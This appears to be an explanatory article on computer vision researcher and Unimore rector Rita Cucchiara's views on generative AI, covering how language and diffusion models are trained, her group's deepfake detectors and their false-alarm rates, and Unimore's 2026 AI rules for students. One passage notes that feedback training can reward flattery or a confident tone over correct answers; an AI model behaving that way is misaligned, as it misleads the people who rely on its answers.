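# Rita Cucchiara on generative AI, ChatGPT and the risks of AI to society

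## Rita Cucchiara and her account of what generative AI is

Rita Cucchiara is an Italian computer engineer who has spent her career on computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that gets computers to recognise what is in an image or video. Since 1 November 2025 she has also been rector of the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia (Unimore), the first woman to hold the post in a history that goes back 850 years, according to the university's magazine, focusUnimore (2025). Much of what she tells the press is about generative AI, systems that produce new text, images, sound or video after learning the patterns of existing examples. The best known is ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022.

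She builds the technology herself, as head of Unimore's computer vision laboratory, AImageLab, where more than 100 people have worked since 1998. Her official curriculum at Unimore lists her as full professor of computer engineering and director of the university's AI research centre. She has also worked on Italian policy. In 2020 she coordinated the AI working group for the national research plan, according to the biographical note under her seminar abstract *In Relazione con l'AI*, and she later sat on the committee for Italy's national AI strategy for 2024–2026. From 2018 to 2021 she directed the national AI laboratory of CINI, a consortium of Italian universities, according to her speaker's biography at the OECD. She has been on the board of the Italian Institute of Technology, a large public research foundation, since 2021 at the latest. The seminar note dates the seat from 2022, but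 Italchamber's *Rita Cucchiara*, a speaker's page from her years at the CINI laboratory, already lists it.

Cucchiara has a professional stake in AI. Her university recently set up an AI centre in Modena with the chipmaker Nvidia, and companies come to her group for expertise. "We do not compete with OpenAI", she told La Repubblica in the spring of 2026, according to AImageLab's *Rita Cucchiara’s Interview on La Repubblica* (2026). Her group adapts open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, to the needs of particular firms. In June she argued at Forum PA, a public administration conference, that Italy should produce AI as well as use it responsibly, according to Bologna 2000's *La Rettrice Unimore porta l’intelligenza artificiale dentro l’alleanza tra università, imprese* (2026).

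### One intelligence or many

Cucchiara wrote the seminar abstract for the University of Macerata in the academic year 2022–23. Its reading list includes a paper from April 2023, so she was writing within months of ChatGPT's release. She mostly asks questions, and she describes being "in relation with AI" as an ill-posed problem in the mathematical sense. A problem is well posed if it has a solution, the solution is unique, and a small change in the data changes the solution only a little. Many problems in computer vision fail this test. For example, recovering a three-dimensional scene from a single photograph is ill posed because many different scenes would give the same photograph.

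She then asks what AI is now, and whether there is one intelligence or many. A single kind of model might cover them all, which she takes to be the proposal behind foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. She calls ChatGPT their current prima donna ("attuale primadonna"). She also asks whether computer vision is now solving the problem of recognition, and what it means for AI systems to cooperate with people. "Perhaps they are all open questions", she writes (in Italian). She does not answer them, but briefly urges responsibility and warns against demonising technology in advance.

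The reading list reflects Cucchiara's research background and includes two of her group's papers on handwriting. *Handwritten Text Generation from Visual Archetypes* (2023) describes a system that produces images of handwritten text, and *Learning to read L'Infinito* (2021) uses artificial training images to teach a computer to read handwriting. Her laboratory routinely used machine-made examples in its research before the public had heard of ChatGPT.

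The blurb of her 2021 book for general readers, *L'intelligenza non è artificiale* ("Intelligence is not artificial"), gives an earlier answer to her own question. It says that AI has stopped trying to reproduce human reasoning and is no longer an "imitation game", the name Alan Turing gave in 1950 to a test in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. AI has instead become, according to the blurb, a different form of intelligence that learns from data and experience, with humans as its teachers and judges. Publishers often write blurbs, so this is weaker evidence of her views than the abstract. A year after the book came out, the most successful AI product yet was a program that had learned by imitating human writing. AI was clearly still imitating people, though the claim about reasoning can be defended, since imitating what people write need not involve thinking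 the way they do.

In November 2023 Cucchiara signed an open letter, *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*, which urged the Italian government to support rules for generative models in the EU AI Act. The signatories described models of "gigantic complexity" that performed surprisingly well across language tasks, but they also called the technology recent and still partly immature. Among its flaws they listed unpredictable errors, known as hallucinations, and the difficulty of explaining why a model gives a particular answer. Because the letter is a joint text, outsiders can't tell which sentences are hers, but she put her name to its description of both the models' surprising performance and their unreliability.

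### "Statistical reconstruction"

Her most compact account of the technology comes from an interview that the Bologna daily Il Resto del Carlino published on 22 August 2026. The headline, which appears in Zazoom's *La rettrice Rita Cucchiara* (2026), attributes to her the view that AI "è ricostruzione statistica" (is statistical reconstruction) and that not using it is anachronistic. Editors usually write headlines, so this one may shorten what she said, and her opening answers deal with Unimore's new rules on AI rather than how the technology works. Because the headline also recommends using AI, it would be a mistake to read the phrase as a dismissal.

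Both words have a fairly exact technical sense, which is easiest to see in a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. This is a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers) that takes in a stretch of text and predicts the next piece. The pieces, or tokens, are words and parts of words. The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

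$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Emilia-Romagna is" and, to keep the arithmetic short, only three tokens can come next.

| Next token | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
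|---|---|---|---|
| Bologna | 2 | 7.39 | about 0.67 |
| Modena | 1 | 2.72 | about 0.24 |
| Parma | 0 | 1.00 | about 0.09 |

The program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. With these scores it writes "Bologna", the correct answer, two times out of three. About one time in four it writes "Modena", which is wrong but reads just as well. Developers can make this mistake rarer by dividing all the scores by a number smaller than 1, called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5 the scores become 4, 2 and 0, and the probability of "Bologna" rises to about 0.87. But a lower temperature favors the token with the top score whether or not it is correct, so if "Modena" had the top score, the mistake would become more frequent.

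The scores come from training. Developers take existing text, hide the next token, and compare the network's probabilities with the token that really came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the right token. In the example it is about 0.41, and it would be zero if the network had given "Bologna" a probability of 1. A procedure then shifts the adjustable numbers slightly to reduce the penalty. This pushes the score of "Bologna" up in proportion to 0.33, the distance between its probability and 1, and pushes the scores of "Modena" and "Parma" down in proportion to their probabilities, 0.24 and 0.09. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. "Statistical" is accurate because the network fits probabilities to data, and "reconstruction" is accurate because it is trained to restore missing tokens.

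A network fresh from this training continues a text, which is not the same as answering a question. To get from there to ChatGPT, OpenAI added training on human feedback. People first write good answers for the model to imitate. They then compare pairs of answers to the same question, and a second network learns to give a higher score to the answer that people preferred. If it scores two answers $r_A$ and $r_B$, its estimate of the chance that a person prefers A is

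$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

which is softmax again with two candidates. A lead of one point corresponds to a chance of about 0.73. Finally the developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

Her phrase starts to fit less well at this stage, because there is no hidden original to restore. The model moves towards what people liked, and people sometimes prefer a confident tone or flattery to a correct answer. Recent models also train on mathematics and programming problems where software can check the result. They are rewarded for any answer that passes the check, even if no human has ever written it.

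The word fits diffusion models much better, and her field may explain why she chose it. These image generators, which include the Stable Diffusion model mentioned in the open letter, start from random noise and remove it step by step. In training, developers mix a real picture with noise. The damaged picture is $\sqrt{a}$ times the original plus $\sqrt{1-a}$ times random noise, where $a$ runs from 1 (picture intact) down to 0 (noise alone). The network estimates which part of the damaged picture is noise, and it is trained to reduce the squared error of that estimate. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts some of the estimated noise, and repeats this a few dozen times. A written prompt can steer the process because the training pictures came with captions. Training is therefore a form of image restoration, but when the program generates a new picture, there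 is no original under the noise to restore.

This partly answers the question from Macerata. Language models and diffusion models work quite differently, but they learn in much the same way. In both cases, developers damage some data and train a network to repair it. This is evidence that a single method works for both text and images, but it doesn't settle whether the results amount to one intelligence.

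### What the phrase does not rule out

Descriptions like "statistical reconstruction" do not by themselves show that a system cannot reason. People often argue that a system that only predicts words cannot reason, but this assumes that good prediction never takes reasoning, which looks false. For example, a system may have to continue the text "387 × 46 =". Hardly any document contains that exact calculation, so memory is of little help, and to predict thousands of such lines correctly the system has to multiply. Training does not guarantee that a network will learn to multiply, and early language models were bad at it. But softmax is only the last step, and the billions of operations that produce the scores could in principle carry out almost any calculation.

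A much harder case has since come from mathematics. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A hundred points spaced one unit apart give 99 such pairs if they form a line and 180 if they form a ten-by-ten grid. Erdős showed that a grid with well-chosen spacing gives even more, with the count growing slightly faster than $n$, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any positive number $\varepsilon$, however small, he expected the count to stay below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. The technology news site The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. The problem had been open for eighty years, so the model cannot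 have been reproducing an answer from its training text.

Cucchiara does not seem to have commented on this result, but someone who holds her view could say that it changes nothing. On this view, the phrase describes how the output is produced, and the model still wrote its proof token by token, from probabilities. It reconstructed patterns of argument and combined them in a way that nobody had tried. Human mathematicians arguably do something similar. This is a fair reply, but if "reconstruction" covers new proofs of that difficulty, the term is no longer a guide to what AI will fail to do. In fairness to Cucchiara, the headline contains no claim that it is.

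A better reply gives up the claim about limits and keeps a claim about trust. Other people can check a proof line by line, and a wrong attempt does little harm because the check exposes it. Most people who ask a chatbot a question have no such check available. The probabilities behind its fluent sentences measure how well each word fits the patterns the model has learned, which is often but not always a good guide to the truth. If the model draws "Modena" as the capital of Emilia-Romagna, someone who doesn't already know that the capital is Bologna can't tell from the sentence alone that the answer is wrong.

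## Misinformation and deepfakes

If a chatbot wrongly names Modena as the capital of Emilia-Romagna, a user who believes the claim and repeats it is making an honest mistake. A profile by FBK, a research foundation in Trento, says its physicist Riccardo Gallotti, who runs a six-million-euro European project against false content online, dislikes the term "fake news" and prefers "misinformation", which results from error. *Intelligenza Artificiale e Disinformazione*, a set of lecture slides by Eramo from the University of Teramo, defines disinformation as deliberately spreading false or misleading information to manipulate opinions, influence decisions or create confusion. A language model can write disinformation cheaply, and the text may match an honest mistake word for word, so the only way to tell them apart is to find out who spread the text and what that person knew.

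A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or recording that passes for a real one. EBU Spotlight's *Giorgia Meloni warns of 'dangerous' deepfakes* reports that in May 2026 Meloni, Italy's prime minister, publicly criticized the spread of suggestive AI pictures of her. She said an opponent had passed them off as real.

Cucchiara's own comments on false content are few, and the fullest concerns images. The joint open letter of November 2023 mentions hallucinations, which are unintended errors. *Unveiling the Impact of Image Transformations on Deepfake Detection* (Cocchi, Baraldi and colleagues, 2023), which she co-wrote with five others and which dates from the same autumn, addresses deliberate falsehood. It states that detection "might be the only measure" against generated media that support fake news.

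In October 2024, when Unimore announced a deepfake detector from Cucchiara's laboratory, she said the word "fake" is "often reductive and misleading" and that she would rather talk about artificial or synthetic images. Her examples were the renderings architects make of unbuilt projects and the synthetic images that help train diagnostic systems to recognise rare diseases. She added that people must be aware of the technology's "manipulative potential", and that research into the transparency and reliability of AI-made images matters as much as developing the technology.

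Her preference makes sense because her group also builds generators. The handwriting generator on Cucchiara's Macerata reading list can write new words in a given writer's style, which a forger could also use. In June 2024 she gave a public lecture in Turin on "The Power of Diffusion Models". On the news page that records the lecture, AImageLab also announced a workshop and competition on detecting deepfakes, which it was organising with Lancaster University, Meta AI and the Italian defence company Leonardo.

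The distinction also matters for detection. "Synthetic" describes how an image was made, while "fake" describes how someone uses it, and software that examines the image can only look for signs of how it was made. It can't tell an architect's rendering from a forged news photo if the same generator made both. Even a perfect detector wouldn't flag a genuine photograph of an old riot captioned as if it happened last night.

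### How the group's detectors work

*Parents and Children* (Amoroso, Morelli et al., 2023), which Cucchiara co-wrote, uses COCO, a public collection of photographs with five captions each. The researchers gave every caption to versions 1.4 and 2.0 of the image generator Stable Diffusion, so each version produced five "children" for each real "parent" photo. They released the roughly 1.2 million generated images as a dataset called COCOFake. Because parents and children show roughly the same things, a detector can't do well just by learning which subjects are common among fakes.

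To detect fakes, the team used a network that other researchers had trained on pictures and captions from the web. It turned each image into a list of numbers. The team trained only a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of those numbers with a cut-off. The best combination classified 99.6% of test images correctly when version 1.4 had made the fakes for both training and testing, and 99.0% when the test fakes came from version 2.0 instead.

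The accuracy of a similar network, trained on fewer web images, fell from 97.8% to 84.3% after the same switch. That is only one percentage point above the 83.3% a program would have scored by calling every image fake, because five of every six test images were fake.

The fakes were easy to spot because the generators left common traces in low-level features such as texture. Amoroso and colleagues expected later generators to leave fewer, and they tried to simulate this. They trained two projections of the image features, using one loss $L_{fr}$ that falls when real images sit near real ones and fakes near fakes, and another loss $L_c$ that falls when a parent sits near its own children:

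$$L_{style} = L_{fr} - L_c \qquad L_{content} = L_c - L_{fr}$$

The style projection keeps the traces, and the content projection mostly discards them. The team compared the two using AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random real photo (50% is guessing). AUC was above 99% for the best detectors that used style and at most 86% for those that used content alone. So a generator that left no common traces would have been much harder to catch, though not impossible.

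Compressing or shrinking the images also made fakes harder to detect. With version 2.0 fakes, the AUC of the style detector built on the strongest network fell from 99.9% to 93.3% after JPEG compression, and to 86.7% when the team shrank the images to 64 pixels, about the size of a thumbnail. A slight blur made almost no difference. Phones and websites compress and shrink pictures all the time, so a forger may not need to do anything extra to make a fake harder to detect.

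Baraldi, Cocchi and colleagues, including Cucchiara, built a detector called CoDE to withstand this kind of handling (*Contrasting Deepfakes Diffusion via Contrastive Learning and Global-Local Similarities*, 2024). Their dataset, D³, pairs each of nearly 2.3 million web photos with four fakes, for 9.2 million fakes in all, generated by three versions of Stable Diffusion and another model, DeepFloyd IF. They saved the fakes in a mix of file formats close to that of real web images, because otherwise a detector can seem to recognise generated images when it has only learned to recognise differences in file compression.

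This time the team trained the network from scratch. In each round it takes equal numbers of real and fake images and makes copies with up to two random alterations, such as blurring, rotation or compression. The network turns every image into a vector of length 1, so that the dot product of two vectors measures how similar the images look to it. For a real photo $r$, the penalty is

$$-\log \frac{e^{t\, r \cdot r'}}{e^{t\, r \cdot r'} + \sum_j e^{t\, r \cdot f'_j}}$$

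where $r'$ is an altered copy of a different real photo, the $f'_j$ are altered fakes, and $t$ is a fixed number. The fraction is softmax again. The penalty is small when the photo lies much closer to the other real photo than to any of the fakes, and fakes get the mirror image of the same treatment. A further penalty of the same form compares small crops with large ones, because the signs of generation often sit in fine detail.

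After training, a simple classifier labels each new vector as real or fake. The linear version learns from both real and fake images, while the "one-class" version learns only from real photos and labels anything that doesn't resemble them as fake.

The linear version was right 98.0% of the time on clean images from the four familiar generators, and 95.7% of the time after random alterations. It did worse on unfamiliar generators, catching 82.5% of fakes from eight diffusion models that were absent from the training data, and only 67.1% of those from Kandinsky 3. The one-class version caught 94.7% of the unfamiliar fakes, but it also flagged 8.1% of real photos as fake, three times as many as the linear version.

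Unimore called CoDE the most accurate technology in the world for recognising deepfakes, with accuracy above 97%, compared with about 60% for people. The 97% figure is fair for clean images from familiar generators. In the same announcement, Unimore acknowledged that heavy compression could make the system fail and that nobody yet knew how well it would work on images from all recent generators.

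### Detectors in 2026

Both papers are now out of date, since the generators they tested are from 2024 or earlier. Detectors can age quickly. In the CoDE paper, a well-known detector from 2020, trained on an earlier type of generator, caught about 1% of the fakes in D³.

Recent work suggests that the problem persists. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) cites a benchmark of hard AI images on which almost all off-the-shelf detectors mistook the fakes for real photos. It also confirms, in one of its own image collections, that detectors can respond to traces of compression rather than of AI generation. In November, *Déjà VAE* (2026) showed that a widely used benchmark overstates how well detectors work outside the laboratory.

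One problem is that researchers have mostly tested detectors on clean images straight from the generator. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) warns that such results may not hold for compressed files, screenshots and photos of screens, and it collects images from circulating posts instead. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) also uses circulating images, taken from posts on X to which users had attached corrective notes. This is the right direction, but somebody first has to establish whether each picture is fake, and the cases where people manage this may be the easier ones.

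### How often an alarm is right

Even a good detector can give mostly false alarms. As an illustration, suppose a detector is right 95% of the time on both real and fake images, and a website runs it on 10,000 images of which 1%, or 100, are fake. It catches 95 of the fakes. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 real images, which is 495. Of its 590 alarms, then, only 95 are right:

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.16$$

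The assumed 95% is close to what CoDE achieved on altered images. The table repeats the calculation with the published figures, again assuming that 1% of images are fake.

| Detector and test | Real photos it passes | Fakes it catches | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The illustration | 95% | 95% | 16% |
| CoDE linear, altered images | 95.6% | 95.8% | 18% |
| CoDE linear, unfamiliar generators | 97.3% | 82.5% | 24% |
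| CoDE one-class, unfamiliar generators | 91.9% | 94.7% | 11% |

The one-class version catches many more unfamiliar fakes, but its alarms are correct less than half as often as the linear version's. When fakes are rare, the error rate on real photos matters most. For about nine in ten alarms to be correct, the detector in the illustration could wrongly flag only about one real photo in a thousand.

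Another option is to run two detectors and act only when both raise the alarm. If their mistakes were independent, which they probably aren't, two 95% detectors would be right in about 78% of their joint alarms. *Fusion Under Component Failure* points to an old result from software engineering that separately built components fail together far more often than independence predicts. *Déjà VAE*, however, presents combining its method with detectors that cope well with processed images as promising, so the gain seems to depend on whether the detectors have different weaknesses.

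Detection is still useful. In the illustration, a newsroom can check 590 images instead of 10,000 and still find 95 of the 100 fakes. If a fact-checker only tests images that already look suspicious, and half of them are fake, 95% of the same detector's alarms are correct. But the false alarms rule out automatic punishment. A website that deleted every flagged image would delete about five real ones for each fake, and *Déjà VAE* warns that a false accusation can harm a real person.

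The 1% is a guess, and it will probably rise as people use generators for ordinary purposes. More of the alarms would then be correct about an image's origin, but they would matter less because most synthetic images would be harmless, like those Cucchiara described.

### Labels and provenance records

Images can be labelled when a machine makes them, for example with a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can read. The 2023 suggestion that detection might be the only measure therefore now looks too strong. Unimore's press office wrote in 2024 that rules requiring watermarks would be welcome but might not be enough. One reason is that watermarks can be switched off. In the group's own work, Amoroso and colleagues turned off Stable Diffusion's invisible watermark so that it would not give their fakes away. They had a good scientific reason, but anyone who runs an open model can do the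 same, so labels work best on images made by people who don't intend to deceive.

FBK describes provenance records as a complement to detection that attaches cryptographically verifiable metadata to content from the moment someone creates it. For instance, a camera can compute a short digital fingerprint of a picture and sign it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the picture hasn't changed since it was signed. Editing software can add a signed entry for each alteration.

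Signed provenance records avoid the base-rate problem because a valid signature is extremely hard to forge, however rare fakes are. But a missing signature is very weak evidence that a photo is fake, since most existing photos have none and a screenshot doesn't preserve it. A signed photo can also mislead, because someone can use a signing camera to photograph a deepfake on a screen. Provenance would help a newspaper prove that its pictures are its own sooner than it would help a reader judge an unsigned picture in a group chat, where a detector may still be the only tool available.

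These records are less useful for text. A signature can show which newspaper published an article but not whether the article is true. If someone copies out a model's false sentence by hand, the copy carries no trace of the model.

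## Education and work

A student who retypes a chatbot's paragraph into a thesis leaves no trace of the model, which makes it hard for a university to write enforceable rules on AI. Unimore issued its own rules in the summer of 2026, about nine months into Cucchiara's term as rector. Although they are the university's decision rather than her personal statement, she defended them in two interviews that August, and they are the fullest example of her views put into practice.

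### What students may do

Unimore's *Linee guida per l'utilizzo di strumenti di intelligenza artificiale* (2026) bars students from using generative AI in exams, in mid-term tests or in writing a thesis unless the teacher or the responsible committee has explicitly agreed beforehand. Students with disabilities or specific learning disorders keep their authorised aids. Some press coverage suggested that the rules were more permissive. Sky TG24's *Modena, via libera dell’Ai per scrivere tesi di laurea* (2026) opens with graduation cakes that read "110 e lode con ChatGPT" (top marks with ChatGPT) and says that such help will no longer be a secret or an offence.

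In private study, by contrast, the university encourages students to use AI to clarify concepts, test themselves and brainstorm, as long as it doesn't replace their own thinking. In any work they hand in, students must declare whether they used AI, how much and for what purpose. Teachers must state in each course's syllabus how far students may use AI, and must choose exams that reveal deep understanding and the student's own contribution, whether or not the student used AI. Undeclared use counts as misrepresenting one's own contribution and can lead to disciplinary proceedings.

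Unimore also prohibits entering personal data, confidential documents or unpublished research into any system it has not authorised. Data still count as personal when names are replaced with labels such as "Subject A". The university handed out more than 30,000 licences for two Google products. Sky TG24 describes Gemini Edu as a tool for exploring complex topics and NotebookLM as one for managing notes and sources. Under the university's contracts, suppliers do not train their general models on what users type in. AI literacy courses for students and staff were due to start in September.

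In the Resto del Carlino interview of 22 August, which Zazoom excerpts, Cucchiara said that the guidelines "do not liberalise" the use of AI, but permit it when the teacher thinks it appropriate and consents. The text of the guidelines supports this. She also said that the rules respond primarily to guidance from the European Commission, and that many Italian universities had already taken the same approach. The headline includes her view that not using AI is anachronistic.

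EU law explains the document's literacy courses and strict treatment of automated grading, but the EU AI Act lets universities decide whether a student may use a chatbot for a thesis. Italian universities have not all made the same choice. Sartori (2025) distinguishes the three responses in her title, *Banning, reasoning or waiting*, and considers whether generative AI could widen inequality between universities with different resources. A poorer university might struggle to provide 30,000 licences.

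### One thesis under the rules

Suppose an engineering student is writing a thesis on gearbox faults with a car maker near Modena. Before drafting anything, the student asks the supervisor for permission to use AI. The guidelines don't require the request to take a particular form, so asking in person might be enough, although an email would be wiser. The supervisor lets the student use Gemini to improve the wording of the introduction and find errors in the analysis code, but not to write the analysis itself.

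The student needed no permission to ask a chatbot how gearboxes fail, since that is study rather than drafting. But the distinction is unclear. If the student brainstorms with the chatbot and adopts the structure it suggests for the second chapter, AI has arguably helped to write the thesis.

If a confidentiality agreement covers the company's test data, the student may not enter them into any AI system, even one the university licenses. The student then has to check the code on invented data.

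At the end, the student declares the help with wording and code, and the committee examines the thesis. Committee members can ask why the student chose one statistical test over another, or what would change if a sensor failed. A student who let a chatbot do the analysis may not be able to answer.

Almost everything before that examination depends on trust. Only the student knows whether Gemini also wrote the analysis, and a student who never asked for permission can hand in the same thesis with no declaration. Cucchiara seems to accept this. According to the Carlino's summary of the interview, she said of the thesis that the point is also to trust "our students".

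### Enforcement and honesty

She also makes a more practical argument against banning AI in universities. She told the Corriere di Bologna on 3 August that a ban is "like fighting windmills" and that the challenge is to use AI well, according to Zazoom's *La rettrice dell' Unimore* (2026). Judging by its headline, Zazoom's *L' Università di Bologna e l' uso dell' intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reports that the University of Bologna also considers a ban impossible and anti-plagiarism software not very effective. That software looks for passages that match existing texts, but chatbots usually write new ones. Like the image detectors, programs that try to recognise machine-written text produce false alarms, and even a low rate means accusing honest students.

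This is convincing for work that students do at home but not for exams, because universities can keep AI out of exams by supervising them. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment at Middlebury College in the United States in which staff supervised students at computers in a laboratory. Almost nobody in the group that was not allowed to use AI used it.

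For theses, the argument also counts against Unimore's own rule, which is a ban with exceptions. If the university can't catch students who ignore a total ban, it can't catch those who ignore the requirement to ask first. Permission can, however, change the incentive to hide the help. If a student thinks the chance of being caught is one in a hundred, only a penalty a hundred times as bad as the hidden help is good will deter them. But if the supervisor readily agrees to the help, the student has much less to gain from hiding it.

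So whether students declare their AI use honestly probably depends on how much use their supervisors allow. If a supervisor allows none, a truthful declaration admits to breaking the rules, and the students who most need to declare have the strongest reason not to. A more permissive supervisor doesn't solve the problem of a student who wants the chatbot to write whole chapters, because no sensible supervisor would agree to that. Even honest students may find it hard to say how much they used AI over six months. A supervisor could ask for the chat history, but a dishonest student can use a second account. The rule that exams must test understanding is therefore more useful than the declaration, because it can work even when students lie.

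### Does AI help students learn?

Even a rule that everyone obeyed would be bad if AI stopped students from learning. The most worrying evidence is *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, a randomised trial by Liu, Sweet and colleagues from October 2026, with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large American public university. Some classes got an AI tutor built into the course and others did not. Access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections of the same course. If grades follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile.

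Students with the tutor were also much less active in the course's online learning system, by 0.90 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor may have reduced engagement with existing learning activities. The estimated losses in grades were larger for first-generation students, whose parents did not go through university.

Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 SD, but a result at least that far from zero would occur by chance nearly one time in ten even if the tutor had no effect. Students in a section share a teacher, so the number of instructors (30) is a better measure of the experiment's size than the number of students (2,379). Final grades may also include coursework and participation, and so measure more than what students know.

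A larger trial found the opposite. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science, technology and mathematics. They let teachers design their own AI tools and gave them technical help. Many built coaches that ask questions instead of giving answers, and others built practice tutors or simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers drew lots to decide which classes would start at once and which would wait a term. They then compared how exam scores had changed since earlier years:

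$$\text{effect} = (\text{AI classes now} - \text{before}) - (\text{waiting classes now} - \text{before})$$

The subtraction removes both lasting differences between classes and any trend that affects them all. Students took the exams without AI, typically on paper and under supervision. Scores rose by 0.26 SD when the researchers counted each class once, and by 0.32 SD when they counted students. The first estimate has a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.51, so the true gain could be large or close to zero. The researchers detected no change in engagement.

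Li and colleagues credit the teachers' freedom to design the tools. This explanation is plausible, but they did not compare teachers' designs with a standard tutor in the same courses, and the two trials differ in other ways, including how they measured learning. The explanation matters for Unimore, where teachers also decide how students may use AI. But a teacher who writes "AI permitted for brainstorming" in a syllabus is limiting how students use AI, which is different from designing a tool. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, complains that teachers have no clear guidance or evidence on how to bring AI into their courses.

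The Middlebury experiment is the closest to writing an actual thesis, because the students wrote with ordinary chatbots. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Only some could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they led by 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, and also wrote better new essays without help.

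The gains depended on how students used the chatbot. Those who used it mainly to explain things kept an advantage, while those who had it write for them handed in better essays the first time but had no advantage a week later. This matches the distinction in the Unimore guidelines between support and substitution. The evidence is weak, though, because students chose how to use AI and the second group was tiny: the reported percentages imply about seven people, if about half the 211 students had access. A 35-minute task is also a poor model of a thesis, which takes months and gives a student far more to delegate.

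Strict limits on AI use may also reduce learning. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) tested 334 university students preparing for an exam. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read on their own first.

Students also have to use the tools. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) concluded from a two-year trial of an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee schools that the main obstacle was getting pupils to engage with it. The number of licences Unimore has handed out is therefore a poor measure of success.

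On balance, the trials support the uses that Unimore encourages, explanation and practice, more than AI-written drafts. They give less reason to think that handing out a general chatbot will lead to those uses, and the result from Liu and colleagues suggests that it may not.

### Producing AI in Italy

At Forum PA in June 2026, Cucchiara said Italian AI should start from the country's data, regions and industrial supply chains, according to Bologna 2000. The industries around Modena include the sports-car makers of the "Motor Valley", medical technology and food production, all of which she said need advanced solutions.

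The strategy makes sense for a group that doesn't try to compete with OpenAI. A gearbox maker's fault records are not on the internet, so a general model has probably not been trained on them, and the maker may prefer to keep them on its own computers. The risk is that general models become good enough for a firm to buy one and add its own records, with little need for a local laboratory. Unimore relies on Google for the tools it gives its students. A university can study with one company's product and build another, but this reliance shows how much easier it is to buy AI than to produce it. According to AImageLab's summary of her La Repubblica interview that spring, Cucchiara warned that relying on outside technology could weaken Europe.

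She also told Forum PA that Italy must offer young researchers better conditions, to keep them in the country or bring them back from abroad. She had earlier blamed pay in La Repubblica: "It is not a problem of vocation, but of salaries." If she is right, better training alone won't keep them in Italy, and it may make them more attractive to foreign employers.

### Jobs

In her La Repubblica interview, Cucchiara said that collaboration between universities and companies can generate new job opportunities, along with startups and patents. This is not a forecast about overall employment, since a country can build a strong AI industry while its offices need fewer clerks. She also argued that professionals and public employees, as well as students, need AI literacy, critical thinking and an awareness of ethics and privacy.

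Cucchiara told the Corriere di Bologna that everyone agrees Unimore needs a reorganisation with technologies that make administrative work easier. Headlines that Zazoom collected beside the interview show the trade union CISL protesting that a reorganisation threatened the university's departments. The headlines don't mention AI, so the dispute may have been about something else, but evidently not everyone agreed on the reorganisation.

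The guidelines let administrative staff use approved AI systems to draft documents, extract data and look up regulations, but a person remains responsible for every decision. That requirement protects the public from unaccountable decisions, but staff could still lose their jobs. If AI lets one employee prepare twice as many documents, the university can follow the guidelines with fewer employees, or it can keep them all and offer a better service.

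Research on workers' skills partly supports her call for training. According to Contractor and Reyes's review, AI often raises output while people are using it, but studies disagree about whether they work better afterwards without it. Customer-support agents seem to have learned from it. Senior patent lawyers improved after working with an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. Software developers who had relied on AI while learning a new programming library did much worse on a test without it. New graduates are more like the junior lawyers, so a course in using AI may help them less than practice at doing the work without it.

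## Human oversight and claims of catastrophic risk

Unimore's rule that a person must answer for every administrative decision fits an idea Cucchiara wrote down three years earlier. In *Macchine che riconoscono?*, the abstract for her Macerata seminar, she writes that Europe surely wants an AI that is "non antropomorfica ma antropocentrica" (not human-like but human-centred). She also mentions the duties to be responsible and not to demonise technology in advance.

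"Human-like" describes how a system looks or behaves, while "human-centred" describes whom it serves and who stays in charge. A system can be one without the other. A chatbot that apologises for its mistakes is human-like and can still serve a student who is revising. Software that picks warehouse workers for dismissal by their speed isn't human-like, but it isn't human-centred either if no manager can overrule it. Cucchiara attributes the aim of human-centred AI to Europe and treats the meaning of safe and reliable AI as a matter for debate, even more among lawyers and scholars of society and the humanities than among engineers. Her use of "human-centred" therefore doesn't commit her to any limit on what a system may decide alone.

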